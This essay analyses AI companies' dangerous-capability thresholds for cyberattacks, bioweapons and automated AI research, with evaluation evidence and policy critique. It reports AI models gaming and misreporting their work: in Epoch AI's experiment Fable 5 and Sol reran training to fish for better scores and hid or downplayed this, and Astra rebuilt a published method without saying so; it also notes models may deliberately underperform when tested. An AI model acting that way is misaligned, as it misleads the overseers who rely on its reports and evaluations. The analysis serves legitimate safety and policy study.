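In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber and introduced safeguards, including a program that gives trusted users more access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements. Anthropic does restrict cyber abilities in practice. It releases the same underlying model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers can use it directly. But without a threshold, Anthropic could drop its cyber safeguards without violating its policy on dangerous abilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but still finds their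 exclusion odd.

GPT-6 Astra has reached OpenAI's highest cyber level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed it on September 1. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. Astra had reached this level before anyone had tested it against most definitions of AGI.

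### One of a few hundred specialists

Anthropic's upper biology threshold comes closer to a definition of genius than anything else in these frameworks. A model crosses it if a team could develop and use a new chemical or biological weapon, from start to finish, with the model in place of a world-leading specialist. The weapon must also be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of these specialists, and a footnote suggests that "small" means hundreds.

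This is a working definition of exceptional ability in one field. If 500 of the world's eight billion people qualify, that is one in 16 million, far rarer than the one in 4,000 whom Galton called eminent. But most people have never studied the subject. If 50,000 have the relevant training, the 500 are the top 1% of them, which matches the "Virtuoso" level in Morris and colleagues' scheme.

The definition avoids several problems with Amodei's "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". It specifies one field, a job to be done, and the people who would use the model. Reputation and past achievements are irrelevant. The word "novel" does require some originality, because the team can't follow an existing recipe.

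Replacing a specialist is also easier than equaling one. The PhDs already have many of the skills they need, so the model only has to supply the ones they lack. It could be worse than a specialist at teaching, running a laboratory or choosing research problems, and the PhDs still wouldn't need to recruit one.

Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it conceded that many models already gave significant help in the literal sense of the words. Anthropic (2026) said it changed the wording to more closely track the danger it was worried about.

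The new wording lowered the amount of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, but narrowed the kind of help that counts, from any significant help to replacing scarce experts. Mowshowitz objects that the narrower version ignores other ways a model could help. For example, a model that let a team of ordinary graduates succeed by trial and error might not count as a substitute for an expert.

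Changing a threshold just as models approach it invites suspicion. In June, a month after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, but said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the wording of the old threshold, which Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed. The old wording was a poor test, since a good reference library could also meet it. But because Anthropic both writes the thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, it should publish its verdict under both the old and new versions whenever it changes one.

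### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence from the last of these decisions. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two research scenarios, one about rare earths and the other about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Fourteen of 16 participants in the rare-earth scenario and 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored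 higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Feasibility matters more than speed for this threshold, because a team with millions of dollars can easily spare 15 working days. It can't easily buy the judgment of a leading specialist, and on this evidence Mythos 5.2 doesn't supply it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* similarly observes that most of Anthropic's case about the previous model rested on exercises with people in which the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice.

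Mowshowitz agrees with the November verdict but wants to know what score would have reversed it. The lack of a pass mark is a serious gap because outsiders can't check the decision without one. Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Some teams reported problems with the software around the model, so the same model might have done better with better software.

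Evidence about beginners is relevant to the lower threshold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than an exam score because the novices had to do the laboratory work themselves.

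However, a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it, a trial with 76 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. The models in the trial were also more than a year old by the time Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2.

Companies have treated models as crossing the lower threshold before having proof. Anthropic has done so with its most capable models since May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although it said it did "not have definitive evidence". At the lower threshold, Anthropic requires classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, attempts by hired testers to get around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model. At the upper threshold, it promises protections at least as strong for a wider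 range of uses, and advice to governments on detecting the most worrying threats.

These safeguards also block harmless questions from legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. As a result, even a student asking a basic question about cells could be refused.

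### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want to compare companies' thresholds on a common scale, and they use expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, $N$, by the chance of success, $P$, and the harm per success, $h$. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it:

$$\Delta H=N_{\text{AI}}P_{\text{AI}}h_{\text{AI}}-N_0P_0h_0$$

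Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm is $60 million, so AI has added $40 million.

Access to the model matters as much as its abilities. Suppose AI would add $40 million in harm with public access, and vetting customers would cut that to a tenth, or $4 million. With a risk threshold of $10 million, the developer could offer the model to vetted customers but not to the public.

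Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

They stress that these figures are illustrative. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and they leave out any benefit defenders get from using AI, even though nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. The $1 billion benchmark also doesn't quite match California's law, which refers to a single incident, while their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

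#### A provisional floor for cyber

Their proposed minimum threshold, or floor, is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network and doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete all 32 steps with a fixed harness and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all ten of its runs. Of two models released that April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation.

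Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they name, a single success meets this requirement. A model with a 2% chance of completing the attack in each run would cross the threshold 18% of the time in a test of ten runs and 87% of the time in a test of 100. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive figure, such as 1%, would fix this.

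#### Why biology has no floor yet

Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, and researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. Biology has almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks, so there is no data for any of the three quantities in the formula. Experts can estimate them, but there are too few real attacks to check the estimates against. Anterola and colleagues also found no biology test that covers the whole process, still has room for higher scores, and has been independently validated.

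There is now some evidence that people have tried to use AI to develop biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described several cases in which scientific researchers had used its models for this. A few cases detected by one company aren't enough to establish how many people try, or how often they would succeed.

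Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence that would support a threshold, but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates and the uncertainty in them. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance of success, but only if the improvement came mainly from the stages that now hold attackers back. Otherwise a model could reach the threshold by giving excellent answers about stages that don't hold them back.

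### What a test score can show

Tests of dangerous abilities become too easy, just as other benchmarks do. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts. This doesn't mean the models can do an expert's job, because knowing how to fix a failed experiment is only part of running one.

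A score is also only a lower bound on ability, because someone using a different token budget, harness or set of instructions may get better results from the same model. In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Even without these problems, a model with a 20% chance of completing the attack would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures are not strong evidence that it couldn't complete the attack.

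High scores therefore show that a model has an ability more reliably than low scores show that it lacks one, which is the main reason for setting an alert level below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence. It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

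*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between Anthropic's two biology thresholds, based on how far a model has removed the bottlenecks that hold attackers back. This is a good idea, but the levels should give harder bottlenecks more weight, because a simple count could mislead. In the four-stage example above, a model that removed three easy bottlenecks made success 8 times as likely, while one that reduced the single hard bottleneck made it 25 times as likely.

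### Anthropic's 2026 revision and its critics

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, which required certain safeguards if a model reached a certain ability. The policy implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it couldn't provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) said one reason was that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few of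 them.

Anthropic's other reasons were that governments were moving slowly and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone, especially against theft by the most capable states. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing biology safeguards, but only recommends the much stronger security it thinks more capable models will need. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and explain why it considers the remaining risks justified. A separate list of safety goals is public but not binding.

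Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Admitting in a report that the risk is high would attract much less attention than a pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports, and note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, saying that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

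Williams and Freund largely accept the reply that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. The revision left existing safeguards in place and added a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risks are under control. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

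The argument about competition is a reason to make a pause conditional on what other developers do. The ambiguity of the thresholds is not, though it explains why the old policy failed to persuade governments. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, a cautious developer should act earlier, as Anthropic did at the lower biology threshold, rather than release a model that might be too dangerous.

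In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that its bioweapon classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). It also downgraded its verdict from February. Both sides can cite the report, because the disclosure suggests that such reports can bring failures to light, but the failure went on for eleven months at a company that was checking its own work.

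## Setting the threshold for AI that automates AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a separate threshold for AI that can do AI research. A model could cross it without knowing anything about viruses or hacking. It could still be dangerous, because its developer could use it to build a better model, then use that one to build the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes this feedback loop and calls the fully automated version recursive self-improvement. The loop could produce abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons sooner, leaving less time to measure them and test safeguards.

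Of all safety thresholds, the one for automating AI research comes closest to a threshold of general intelligence. A model that can do the work of top AI researchers could lead to models that cross every other danger threshold, such as being able to help make a pathogen. AI research also requires a wide mix of abilities, including programming, statistics, planning, writing and knowing when to give up on an idea. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in a developer's research workflow and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. This range is still narrower than general intelligence, since a system could do every task on such a list without being able to tell whether two words rhyme.

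How far the loop would go depends on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Suppose each generation of models makes research $s$ times faster, but the next improvement requires $d$ times as much research. If the first generation takes time $T$, generation $n$ takes

$$T\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^{n-1}$$

With $T$ at six months, $s=2$ and $d=1$, the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds a year. In reality something else, such as the supply of chips, would slow the series. Nobody knows the true ratio of $s$ to $d$, and with $d=2$ instead, every generation would take six months and progress would not accelerate.

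### What the three companies say

The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and, for the other two companies, the wording that Anterola and colleagues quote.

| Company | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation | The rate it would expect, and the fastest extended rate it has seen, without much help from AI |
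| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model makes it possible to achieve a generation's worth of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating" as a result | Historical rates |

Anthropic's threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now the company tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

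If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would classify it as "highly capable" and would need an outside review of any Risk Report on it that left out important information. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security problems and suspicious behavior by staff or models. Its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead would also apply.

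### Replacing the staff or doubling the rate

Anthropic's models would pass its replacement test if they could do the work of its entire research staff for no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would pass.

The word "entire" makes this threshold strict. Models that could do everything except choose which projects to fund would not meet it, even if they made the remaining staff far more productive. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR also thought that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

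The doubling test fills this gap. Anthropic would meet it by making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, if automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in compute. A second normal year would multiply that by nine again, so doubling the rate means a gain of

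$$9^2=81$$

and not 18. An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 years of normal progress, because $9^{1.3}$ is about 18.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Faster researchers don't by themselves give a company more chips, so suppose compute in the example still grows threefold. To reach a total gain of 81, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic improvement in one year. If researchers worked twice as fast and algorithms improved twice as fast as a result, the total gain would be $3\times 9=27$, or a year and a half of normal progress.

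Even that is optimistic, because experiments need compute as well as researchers, and people tend to try the best ideas first. If the pace of algorithmic progress rose only with the square root of researchers' output, tripling the pace would take nine times the output. A large increase in code written may therefore mean a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

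### Looking for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that outsiders could apply to any company. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. They then compare the company's latest rate of improvement with its rate in a fixed earlier period:

$$\frac{r}{r_0}\ge 5,\qquad r=\frac{C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}}}$$

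Here $C$ is a model's score, $t$ is its release date and $r_0$ is the earlier rate. The two models must be at least three months apart, so that one quick release can't decide the result.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If a company's rate of progress doubled every year and testers always compared it with the previous year's rate, the ratio would be 2 every time, even after three years, when progress would be eight times as fast as at the start.

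The factor of five comes from reading "several months" in OpenAI's wording as three months. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months puts a company one year ahead of its old trend, as does Anthropic's doubled rate if it lasts a year. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the two thresholds as equivalent in extra progress, and use the fivefold rate as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted.

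They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026:

| Models compared | Scores | Days apart | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 and 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview | 145 and 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 152 and 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29, but too close together to count |

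Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, and they are slightly imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart. But even if both gaps in score were wrong by two points in the direction that raises the ratio, the ratio would be only 3.4, still below the threshold.

A bigger problem is that the rule and Anthropic's threshold are equivalent only for those durations. A company that made progress at four times its old rate for three years would gain nine extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold line. The rule should instead count accumulated extra progress, for example by triggering whenever a company gets a full year ahead of its old trend. The rule also lacks a margin of error, and the baseline in this example depends on just two models.

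### Measuring late or testing early

A rate-based test directly measures the acceleration people are worried about, so it works even if nobody has predicted which skills matter most. But it may detect that a model has crossed the threshold only after the fact. By the time a company meets the fivefold rule, it has already made 15 months of normal progress in three months. Anterola and colleagues point out that the measurement also lags because the newest model can't have contributed to the progress that produced it. The measured rate reflects the help its predecessors gave, and the next rate may be higher. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower.

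Progress can also speed up because a company bought more chips or hired more people, rather than because of AI. Anterola and colleagues reply that fast progress brings other dangers closer whatever its cause, which is a good reason to let the rate of progress alone trigger some safeguards.

Anthropic partly avoids the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. To expect one with any confidence, it needs early evidence of what its models can do. The most direct evidence comes from giving a model a real research problem and seeing how far it gets. In two such experiments in 2026, the models could do much of the work but could not produce a good result.

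#### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that resembles a small, recent Einstein test. Researchers had published a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

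Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not report its reruns at all. A company that used such agents for research would have to check everything they reported.

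Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper, which gave them an unfair advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method without saying so, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the paper's result, which suggests that models are limited by how well they can carry out ideas as well as by how well they can come up with them.

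The experiment lacks the usual human baseline. Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and we don't know how many human researchers given the same problem and 3,000 hours of GPU time would have found anything as good. Sol's score of 15% therefore shows that it fell well short of one successful team, but it may have come closer to a typical one. The result also covers only one method.

#### Shadowing unpublished papers

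In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research that has no single number to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional GPU time to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

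The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering with almost no human help, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering.

The agents failed because of poor judgment. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

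Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were not close to the threshold, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Both experiments are good evidence that the models of summer 2026 could not have replaced Anthropic's research staff. They are much weaker evidence about the doubling test, because an agent that does all the engineering can greatly speed up a human team if people still choose the questions and decide when to abandon an approach. The strongest models of December 2026 are also newer than any in these experiments.

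### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

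*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

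Anthropic says in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

An estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, doesn't settle whether the threshold was met. A different baseline could also raise or lower the ratio. AI was already helping a little by 2025, so the rate without AI was probably lower than METR's baseline, which would raise the ratio. But Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company had seen before AI helped much, and if that was faster than METR's average, the ratio would fall. The causal requirement is easier to meet, because automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause.

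Cotra makes the better case for how Anthropic should act. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic treated its models as crossing the lower biology threshold before it had proof that they did, and the same caution would apply here. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

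Anthropic is far below the threshold set by the fivefold rule. A company can therefore be at one threshold and far below another that is supposed to be equivalent.

The other two companies have published less. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind reports in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has reached neither the company's threshold for accelerating AI research nor a related one for automating it. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Saving several weeks on one project is far less than producing a generation of models in a fifth of the time.

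Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra gives a similar date for superintelligence if the acceleration compounds. Both dates depend on $s$ staying well above $d$. One doubling can't show that it will, especially since most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### Does strength in mathematics predict strength in AI research?

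AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 much faster than people had, so it matters whether AI research will go the same way.

One reason to expect it is that both kinds of work require long chains of reasoning and depend on inventing intermediate steps that nobody has suggested. Krakauer found that models which do well on one academic or programming benchmark for their release date tend to do well on others. A lot of AI research can also be scored automatically, like a proof. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of small language models. They say they don't know how much progress at leading companies comes from work of this kind. If most of that progress does, the skills that solved the mathematical problems may be nearly enough.

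The same family of models has done brilliantly at mathematics and badly at AI research. Anthropic's Fable found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but Fable 5 made no improvement in Epoch AI's experiment. A mathematician working on someone else's conjecture already knows what would settle it, and can check a proof without paying for GPU time. An AI researcher has to decide what evidence would answer a question and whether a disappointing result is bad luck or a dead end.

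When answers are easy to check, an AI system can succeed by making many attempts. OpenAI's models solved about 9% of some 4,000 mathematical problems, which is an excellent result if a program can discard the failures. Suppose agents wrote 4,000 AI research papers and 9% were good. If an expert needed two days to judge each one, finding the good papers would take 8,000 working days, or about 36 years for one person.

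AI reviewers could remove that obstacle if they were reliable. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether a strict AI reviewer would recognize a good one. Testers could find out by giving AI reviewers both strong and weak unpublished papers and comparing their verdicts with experts' verdicts. If the reviewers proved accurate, developers could use them to filter agents' work and train better agents, and AI research might then advance as mathematics did in 2026.
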